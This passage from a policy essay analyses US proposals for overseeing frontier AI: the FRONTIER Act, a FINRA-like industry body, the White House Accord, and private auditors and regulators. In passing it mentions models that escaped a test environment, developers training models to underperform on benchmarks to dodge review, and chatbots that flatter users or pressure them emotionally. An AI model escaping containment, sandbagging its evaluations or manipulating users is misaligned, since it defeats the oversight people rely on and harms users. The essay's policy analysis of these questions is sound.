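Members of Congress proposed narrower bodies. A 2024 bill would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required developers to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying an advanced system. Developers that ignored the requirement would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day. Neither bill became law.

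In February 2026, George Washington University and Vanderbilt University held a one-day meeting of many of the people behind proposals for a new digital regulator. Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026), in *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, had found more than 20 proposals and studies, but the questions they listed after the meeting were basic: whether the agency should have one director or a commission, whether it should license companies, whether the industry should pay for it, and how it could avoid regulatory capture and survive a change of president.

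Recent Supreme Court decisions have made some of these questions harder. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), for example, the court ruled that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks a fine. An AI agency might have to go to court to seek some penalties instead of imposing them itself.

### Vetting without an agency

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The government would see the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that, by its own terms, the order created no licensing requirement.

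On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two models off the market. These controls let the department restrict what American companies send abroad or share with foreigners in the United States. An AI company has customers and engineers from many countries, so an export control can amount to a ban. Congress has exempted most export decisions from the usual rules on public consultation and court review.

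Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI was under no such order, but it initially limited access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After what happened to Anthropic, a company might reasonably doubt that complying with such a request was voluntary. Lawfare's analysis therefore calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not explain how the reviews worked.

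The government's action had some merit. Anthropic itself had decided in April that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. The Commerce Department intervened before any disaster, and the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks. If Congress had passed a law that month to create a new agency, the agency would still have been setting up.

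But the system has most of the drawbacks of licensing without its main safeguards. American developers cannot find out what their models must do to pass, whereas Chinese developers can at least look up how many forbidden questions theirs must refuse. If officials delay a model from a company that has criticised the president, the public cannot tell whether they did so because of the danger or the criticism. Nor can the public tell whether officials have approved a dangerous model.

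### The designs on offer

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, proposes a five-member commission. It could investigate, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders, and he would probably require it to weigh the costs and benefits of its rules. He leaves open whether it should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

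Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would create a cabinet-level agency, permanently ban superintelligence, and pause advanced AI until the agency has rules and a review process. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

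The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. On 19 November three other members, from both parties, released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, which they are still writing (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Anthropic has also drafted a bill, which Politico obtained and published in October. The bill would let the government block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). In November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These include mandatory risk assessments, outside testers, evaluators working inside the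 companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

| Proposal | Form and leadership | Main powers | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | Five members, preferably independent of the president | Investigations, rules, fines and emergency orders; perhaps licences | Sunstein does not discuss it |
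| Ro Khanna's nuclear-style body | Five commissioners, if it copied the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Licences, if it copied the same model | Washington controls reactor safety, so states might lose their say over AI safety |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A cabinet-level agency with an expert advisory board | A ban, a pause, and federal approval before deployment | The sponsors' summary mentions no override |
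| FRONTIER Act | An under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints | Licensing of outside verifiers; the secretary can suspend a model | Overrides state duties on frontier developers in three areas |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal safety rules; the sponsors' announcement names no agency | Safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and emergency orders | States may set stricter rules |
| Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan | Federal law on frontier developers; under the draft, a judge decides whether to block a model | Outside evaluation; Amodei's plan adds power over training | The draft overrides some state laws |

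Anthropic has obvious interests in its own draft. It already does much of what the draft would require, so the rules might burden its rivals more. After what happened in June, it also has good reason to want the government to go to a judge before blocking a model. A waiting period would delay Anthropic's models, but a delay that applies to every company tends to preserve the leader's position. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies are also near the front, had supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. These interests do not make the proposals wrong, and a company trying only to protect its profits would be unlikely to ask for evaluators in its offices.

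The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and a prosecutor could argue that some current models already do. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, even by the sponsors' own account, systems already in use have traits the bill would ban. A narrower definition could solve this problem, but legislators would first have to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to forbid.

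### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act would give larger companies more duties. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Revenue and spending are three-year totals, and each group would also have the duties of the groups listed above it.

| Type of company | Which companies qualify | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
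| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, have a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed private verifier, which can see unredacted records at any time |

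The largest companies' verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a 1% chance of enabling an attack that costs $1 trillion, the expected loss would be $10 billion. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits would pass this test, even if the chance of the attack were 4%. Few people would knowingly accept those odds, particularly when the developer collects much of the benefit and strangers bear the loss. Nobody can estimate such probabilities with much confidence, so a verifier could easily justify agreeing with the company that pays it.

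A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could extend it only by making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

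Under the bill, no other federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make a repeat of what happened in June harder, although the Commerce Department could still use export controls if it gave a different reason. The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophe very narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The act would not apply if a chatbot contributed to a hundred separate suicides. Nor would it apply to flattery, emotional dependence or an answer that quietly favours an advertiser. The under secretary could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, even as training becomes cheaper.

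The office would also be weak. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the definitions establishes it. The commerce secretary alone would appoint the office's under secretary, although the Senate normally confirms officials of that rank. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an earlier draft would have moved the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, out of its parent institute, made it a partial regulator and authorised $100 million a year for it. The summary of the new bill mentions no budget.

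The government would rely on private verifiers instead of hiring many experts, and the companies would choose and pay the verifiers. But the bill would require verifiers to prove that they are independent of the industry, and they could lose their licences if models they had verified turned out to be unsafe. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether verifiers were still independent.

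It may be simpler for the government to do the testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry that barely exists yet. But they would need authority and enough staff. The institute criticised a framework under which CAISI would have to test each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

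Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the earlier draft included whistleblower protections. Leaving those protections out looks like a mistake after the 737 MAX case, in which a Boeing engineer worried about the flight software told the company but not the regulator.

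### Trump v. Slaughter

Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two FTC commissioners whom President Trump dismissed in 2025, sued to keep her job. She relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld FTC commissioners' legal protection against dismissal. In June 2026 the court sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concludes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve, the central bank, now answers to the White House. Sunstein thinks there may be a few more exceptions, but he doubts that Congress could still create an independent AI commission. In 2025, the Supreme Court had already described the Federal Reserve as a uniquely structured, quasi-private body in the tradition of the country's first national banks. It would be hard to argue that an AI commission belongs to that tradition.

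The ruling also undermines the legal protection of members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the NTSB. Congress could give an AI agency the same structure as either body, but probably not the same independence.

A democratic argument for presidential control is that AI may affect national security, jobs and elections, and voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Sunstein still prefers independence, because it would reduce political pressure on the agency. President Trump posted in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

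A president could abuse control of an AI agency by telling it to delay a critic's model or to avoid restricting a friend's. The FRONTIER Act guards mainly against unfair delays, because its emergency orders expire and companies can challenge them. But if a verifier reports an imminent catastrophe and the president wants the model released, the summary includes no requirement that the commerce secretary act. The company would have no reason to sue, and the people in danger might not know about the threat.

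Several substitutes for independence might help a little:

- **A public promise.** Sunstein suggests that the president could promise not to dismiss commissioners without cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would attract attention.
- **Fixed terms.** The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. A term mainly helps an official whom the president does not want to remove.
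- **Dedicated funding.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress cannot starve it through the annual budget. In February 2025 an acting director whom Trump had chosen simply declined the next payment.
- **State regulators.** The president cannot dismiss California's attorney general or the board of its privacy agency.

Of these, only state regulators are beyond the president's control. Gadinis would also move part of the work out of government, to an independent standards board and private auditors. He notes that under the Treasury's plan, a body modelled on Wall Street's FINRA would still report to a Treasury official.

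### The fight over state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. A national law on the same matters could displace much of this state legislation, which is known as preemption.

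Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page first draft of the bill, released in June, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, they argued that AI's risks cross state lines and that only a law written by both parties would survive changes of government. Trahan had already faced strong criticism over preempting state laws.

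The FRONTIER Act would override state law more narrowly, but it drops the time limit. States could not impose new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside verification or incident reporting. They would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors and their power to regulate how businesses use AI, so California's rules on companion chatbots should mostly survive. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, now supports the bill, according to a statement from Trahan on Capitol Releases.

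Companies often complain about having to follow 50 different sets of rules. This is a serious problem for a small firm selling hiring software, but much less so for a frontier developer that has spent over $1 billion on AI, especially when the three state laws have similar requirements. The complaint would be stronger if one state required a company to publish information that another required it to keep secret, or if a single state could in effect decide what the whole country may use.

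Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act worry that state laws could lapse before the federal rules are ready, according to statements on Capitol Releases. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, so for several months they might have neither a state nor a federal duty. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override of state laws until the federal duties took effect.

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, preemption would also weaken the regulators that the president cannot dismiss. The FRONTIER Act would partly make up for this by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue companies that break the federal rules. But an under secretary who answers to the president's cabinet would write those rules, and the attorneys general could only enforce them. The SAFE AI Act would protect states better. Its sponsor, Sara Jacobs, calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that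 states could add stricter rules.

### Capture and slower innovation

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors and can withstand months of delay, so a rule that hurts them may hurt a newcomer more. The FRONTIER Act's thresholds address this problem fairly well, since a start-up with a small model would have no duties under the Act. They do less to stop a regulator from growing too close to the few companies the Act covers.

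Anthropic's draft seems more open to capture in this respect. Its evaluators would not need a licence, so the government would have no simple way to disqualify a lenient one. Amodei's evaluators inside the companies would see more, but Boeing's experience suggests that their independence would depend heavily on who could promote or dismiss them.

Opponents also fear that an agency would slow American companies while their Chinese competitors carried on. The history of drug and nuclear regulation gives them reason to worry, though China's own industry has grown under a prior approval requirement. Most of the American bills would not require approval for every model. The FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model without prior approval and would stop it only in an emergency. The Sanders and Casar bill would halt all advanced development until an agency had written its rules. Because that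 pause has no end date, it could last far longer than its supporters intend.

The 60 to 90 day delay in Amodei's plan is shorter but still significant, since a company may replace its main model several times a year. Whether the delay is justified depends on what the testers would do with the time. CAISI cannot learn much in three months without enough staff and full access to the model.

### What the next Congress may take up

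The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors are still asking experts for advice on their text. Reason reports that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

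A draft Senate bill may matter more. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), drawing on a Reuters report, describes talks on the bill between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The bill would also override state laws. In September the senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have, and the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

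Congress will also have to decide which department takes charge. The FRONTIER Act gives emergency powers to the commerce secretary, while the AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, gives them to Homeland Security. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment.

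The bipartisan proposals generally call for safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks and an emergency power to stop a model. A law along those lines seems more likely than a new commission or department, though it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. It would give the federal government a published procedure for dealing with models that might help someone build a weapon. Children who become attached to chatbots would still depend on the FTC, the states and the courts for protection.

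## An industry-funded standards body on the model of Wall Street's FINRA

While Congress debates how to oversee frontier AI, the companies its bills would cover have been designing their own regulator. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers, is funded by them, and is supervised by a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies have found it much harder to get a public agency to supervise their proposed body than to promise it funding.

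### How FINRA works

Almost every firm that trades shares for the American public has to join FINRA. It has more than 3,000 member firms, and their brokers, about 600,000 people, must register and pass exams. A new firm cannot open until FINRA has checked its finances, managers and plans. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff and trading, and FINRA spends more than $1 billion a year.

FINRA writes rules on matters such as advertising and what brokers may charge. It sends them to the SEC, which usually asks for public comment before approving or rejecting them. FINRA's examiners inspect firms every few years, and risky firms more often. They can demand documents and testimony, and a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA can also fine, suspend or expel members. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about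 $12.6 million, a record penalty at the time. A member can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's board chooses the chief executive, and public members of the board must outnumber industry members. The president cannot dismiss the board members or the chief executive, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* he can dismiss the SEC commissioners who supervise FINRA.

FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), opened in 1939, but Congress did not require brokerage firms to join until 1983. Most had joined long before, because members could give each other discounts that they had to refuse to outsiders.

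### What FINRA has missed

In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found in public price data from Nasdaq, the stock market that the NASD owned, that dealers almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. That kept the gap between the dealers' buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents, and investors paid the difference. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to act on signs of collusion and that the dealers had too much influence over it. The NASD had to separate its regulatory work from the running of the market.

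Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud showed a different weakness. FINRA's own 2009 review found that its staff received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, but the fraud continued until 2009. The staff hesitated partly because Stanford was selling certificates of deposit from an offshore bank, which might not have counted as securities and so might have been outside FINRA's remit.

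*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used the disciplinary records FINRA publishes on brokers and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. A third of those were repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA therefore seems better at exposing bad brokers than at removing them from the industry.

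A public agency would not necessarily have done better. The SEC received detailed warnings about Bernard Madoff for years but missed his fraud, the largest of the period.

### Hassabis's plan

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for frontier models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would set it up under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power.

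The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. The tests would cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as well as signs that a model was deceiving people or evading its safeguards. The body would update them perhaps every quarter. Hassabis suggests it could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

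The computing threshold in *Certified Safe* would become less useful as training became cheaper. Benchmarks avoid that problem, but a developer could escape review by training its model to do badly on them. Hassabis hopes companies would want to qualify for the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab". That is plausible for a company seeking investors, but less plausible for one with something to hide.

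The comparison with FINRA is also inexact, because FINRA approves firms and people and then monitors their conduct, but does not generally test each new investment before firms sell it. Hassabis wants to give a body built like FINRA a job closer to that of the medicines regulator. FINRA's record is therefore better evidence of how an industry-funded body behaves towards its members than of whether such a body could judge an AI model.

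The heads of the three leading companies disagreed about who should have final authority. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while OpenAI's Sam Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States. Fortune (2026) called Hassabis's idea politically astute because the Trump administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing regime but might approve a voluntary system at arm's length from the government. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

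### From a federal watchdog to a private one

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a government version of the plan, in which an independent regulator would vet AI models and report to the SEC. In the version Gadinis described, the body would report to a Treasury official instead. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, attributed the government plan's appeal to the events of June, when export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. AI companies wanted predictable rules, and banks wanted protection from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The plan would have let both industries help set the standards. But it was unclear who would pay, what the tests would cover or how the SEC would supervise companies that were not yet publicly traded.

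OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. The companies also wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on a report in The Information. On 24 September, The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without the government.

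The companies provisionally call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for incident reporting and for testing models before release, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had discussed several well-known people as chief executive. They have given no public sign of a launch since, and it is unclear what the authority could do to a member that ignored it.

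Without federal oversight, the new authority would lack most of what makes FINRA a regulator. A broker who leaves FINRA has to stop dealing with the public, but an AI company could leave the authority and carry on as before. The authority's members would also be more exposed to antitrust law. An agreement among rivals to delay their products would normally invite an antitrust case, and SEC supervision gives Wall Street's self-regulators considerable protection from such cases.

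Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He objects to his largest competitors writing the rules, not to having rules. Hassabis's original plan would have partly addressed this objection by including independent board members and exempting models below the frontier.

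### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, days after the news of the private authority, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The two-page accord sets out four layers of control for frontier models, described in Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

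- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (how far it does what its developers intend) during training and use, including any danger from hacking or from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor that makes the same check
- an independent committee of the company's board that hears from all of them

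The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord creates no legal requirements or penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

Some accounts refer instead to a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the same six signatories and a similar four-point plan, so it is almost certainly the same text under another name. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation that left other questions unanswered.

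The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies agreed one with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

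Each company is supposed to hire its auditor up to a month before it must have the standards that the auditor will check. A good auditor could use that month to argue for stricter standards. But each company sets its own, so a company that chooses easy standards can pass an honest audit.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who pays | Penalties | Public supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Almost all firms that trade shares for the public, by law | Its members | Fines, suspension, expulsion | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals |
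| Hassabis's body | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first and later by law | Mostly the industry | Eventually, exclusion from the American market | Federal oversight, in a form he leaves open |
| Treasury-backed body | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | The SEC, in the July version |
| Companies' own authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | Probably its members | None announced | None |
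| White House Accord | Six companies | Each company hires its own auditor | None | Meetings with a task force |

### Paying your own examiner

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into bonds and paid private agencies to grade them. A bank could show a bond to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006, according to the official American inquiry into the crisis. The agencies had misjudged house prices, but they also had a reason to be lenient, because a strict agency would have lost business to its competitors.

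This comparison is fair to the accord but less fair to Hassabis. Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor and can presumably replace it. With so few frontier developers, an auditor with two clients might lose half its income by failing one of them. Brokers fund FINRA but cannot switch to a competing regulator, and a single body that every AI developer had to use would likewise prevent them from seeking a more lenient auditor.

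A single body would still depend heavily on each member if it had only a few. The average FINRA member pays about 0.03% of the budget, although the largest firms pay far more. If five AI developers shared the cost equally, each would pay 20%, and in the voluntary stage any of them could leave and withdraw its funding. A compulsory levy would solve that problem but would need a law.

Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, accepts that self-regulatory bodies could be part of AI regulation but never the whole. He also warns against a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Nasdaq case supports both points. The NASD failed to stop a practice that had benefited its members, and correcting it took two outside economists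 with public data and a public agency with the power to impose reforms.

### Access, secrecy and the harms left out

Those economists could do their research because Nasdaq's prices were public. As reported, neither the accord nor the companies' authority guarantees outsiders comparable information. The four commitments Mascellino lists do not give auditors a right to test a model or read its training records, and do not require anyone to publish an audit. Auditors would report their findings to the company's board, whose members have a legal duty to the shareholders. FINRA, by contrast, can demand a member's records, and it publishes its penalties with the broker's name.

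Hassabis's framework would allow testing of the model itself, but in the first stage only with the developer's consent, and only shortly before release. Before then, it would not cover unreleased models, such as those that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July. The accord does better here because it also covers training.

Both concentrate on catastrophic dangers. Hassabis's list of tests doesn't cover emotional dependence, privacy or advertising, and a companion app on a small model would be exempt altogether. The accord's reference to alignment is broad enough that an ambitious auditor could examine flattery, which OpenAI's own rules discourage, but no company has to allow this. A body with a narrow remit may receive good warnings about a harm and still decide that it is someone else's responsibility, as FINRA's staff did with Stanford's certificates of deposit.

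The AI plans have not borrowed a Wall Street rule that would be more useful to chatbot users. Brokers must act in an ordinary customer's best interest when they recommend an investment, and FINRA enforces this duty. A chatbot operator under the same duty could not let an assistant recommend a worse hotel because that hotel paid a commission. The operator would also have to ask whether praising every decision a user makes is good for the user. Inspectors would find the duty harder to apply to advice on a quarrel than to advice on shares, but it would directly address the conflict between the company's income and the customer's needs.

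### Expertise and speed

The best reason to accept these weaknesses is that the companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises the case as Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas sees it. The government has little AI expertise, and its procedures are either too slow for the technology or arbitrary when officials hurry. The science of testing models needs large investments that public institutions are badly placed to make. Other countries might also trust an independent body more than one run by the American government alone.

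Expertise is a strong argument for this model. FINRA can pay its chief executive well over $1 million a year, several times what the SEC's chairman earns, and an AI body with similar freedom to set salaries could compete for engineers. But good pay alone will not guarantee their independence. The engineers who checked the 737 MAX on the aviation regulator's behalf still worked for Boeing. A standards body would at least employ its own testers, but it would also need rules on how soon they could return to the companies they had tested.

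A standards body is less certain to act quickly once a public agency supervises it. The SEC can take up to 240 days after publishing a proposed FINRA rule to decide on it. If each change to Hassabis's quarterly tests counted as a rule, two more sets of tests could be due before officials had approved the first. The body could move faster by changing its tests without approval, but that would let a private organisation decide who may sell AI in the United States.

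### How much power a private body may hold

Frazier himself thinks the case for delegation is incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly and faces constitutional barriers that its advocates may underestimate. American courts have long been wary of letting private groups govern their competitors. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later it accepted a revised coal law that let private boards propose prices but left the decision to a federal body.

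FINRA survives on the second pattern, but courts still limit the power of private regulators. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the case, because expulsion would have put the firm out of business on a private body's decision alone. A private horse racing authority that Congress created in 2020 lost in another appeals court two years later because the Federal Trade Commission could not change its rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks.

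A body that companies may freely join or leave, like the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, does not raise this problem, because it exercises no government power. The problem begins at Hassabis's second stage, when failing a test would keep a model off the market. Keeping a start-up's only model off the market for months could ruin it, just as expulsion would have ruined Alpine. To withstand a court challenge, the body would probably need oversight from a public agency that could rewrite its rules and quickly review its refusals. Since the president can now dismiss the heads of nearly any such agency, stronger oversight would also give him more say over which models pass.

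### Standards on the model of accounting

The independent standards board and private auditors that Gadinis proposes would divide the work much as happens with company accounts.

In American accounting, a private board founded in 1973 writes the standards, the SEC requires listed companies to follow them, and private firms audit the accounts. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed a law in 2002 that created a second board, which answers to the SEC, to inspect the auditors. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work, so Andersen could have lost both sources of income by disputing the accounts. The law also replaced voluntary donations to the standards board with a compulsory fee on listed companies, so no company can now punish the board by withholding money.

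An AI standards body would give the auditors in the White House Accord independent standards to check against, rather than ones the companies choose. It would also need inspectors to review the audits, because even in accounting, a profession with more than a century of practice, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023.

Companies can still put pressure on an independent standards board by lobbying politicians. In the early 1990s, the Financial Accounting Standards Board wanted companies to count employee stock options as an expense. Technology companies objected, the Senate condemned the idea by 88 votes to 9, and the board shelved it for ten years. An AI board that wrote a standard on emotional dependence could expect similar pressure.

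### Competing private regulators

Clark and Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets, mentioned in the aviation case, goes further than auditing. The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and obey its rules. The regulators would compete on price and method, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

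Suppose the government decided that companion apps should respond to no more than 2% of farewells with emotional pressure, compared with the 37% that De Freitas and colleagues found. One private regulator might examine what the companies' training rewarded, while another might use software to scan samples of conversations. Each app's owner would choose the regulator that cost less or interfered less. Officials could check the results without understanding either method by downloading the apps, saying goodbye a few thousand times and counting how often the apps responded with emotional pressure.

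This keeps scarce experts in private firms that can pay them, and rewards firms that find cheaper ways to make products safe. Companies would still have a reason to prefer a lenient regulator, but here the government could detect leniency from the results. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers partly follow this idea, but they would judge whether each model's benefits outweigh its risks instead of working towards a measured target.

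Judging private regulators by their results works much less well for rare disasters. If a private regulator carelessly approved a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, its record would probably look perfect for decades. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of waiting for results, which would require the experts it had hoped to do without. Regulatory markets would therefore suit common, countable harms, such as chatbots pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye, but most of the industry's own plans concern rare disasters.

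## Apertus: a language model built by Swiss public institutions

The oversight arrangements described so far all leave private companies to build the chatbots. Swiss public institutions have built a language model themselves. They released it as Apertus, Latin for "open", on 2 September 2025, along with its training data and code. It is far weaker than the best commercial models, but outsiders can learn much more about why it behaves as it does.

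### Who built it and who controls it

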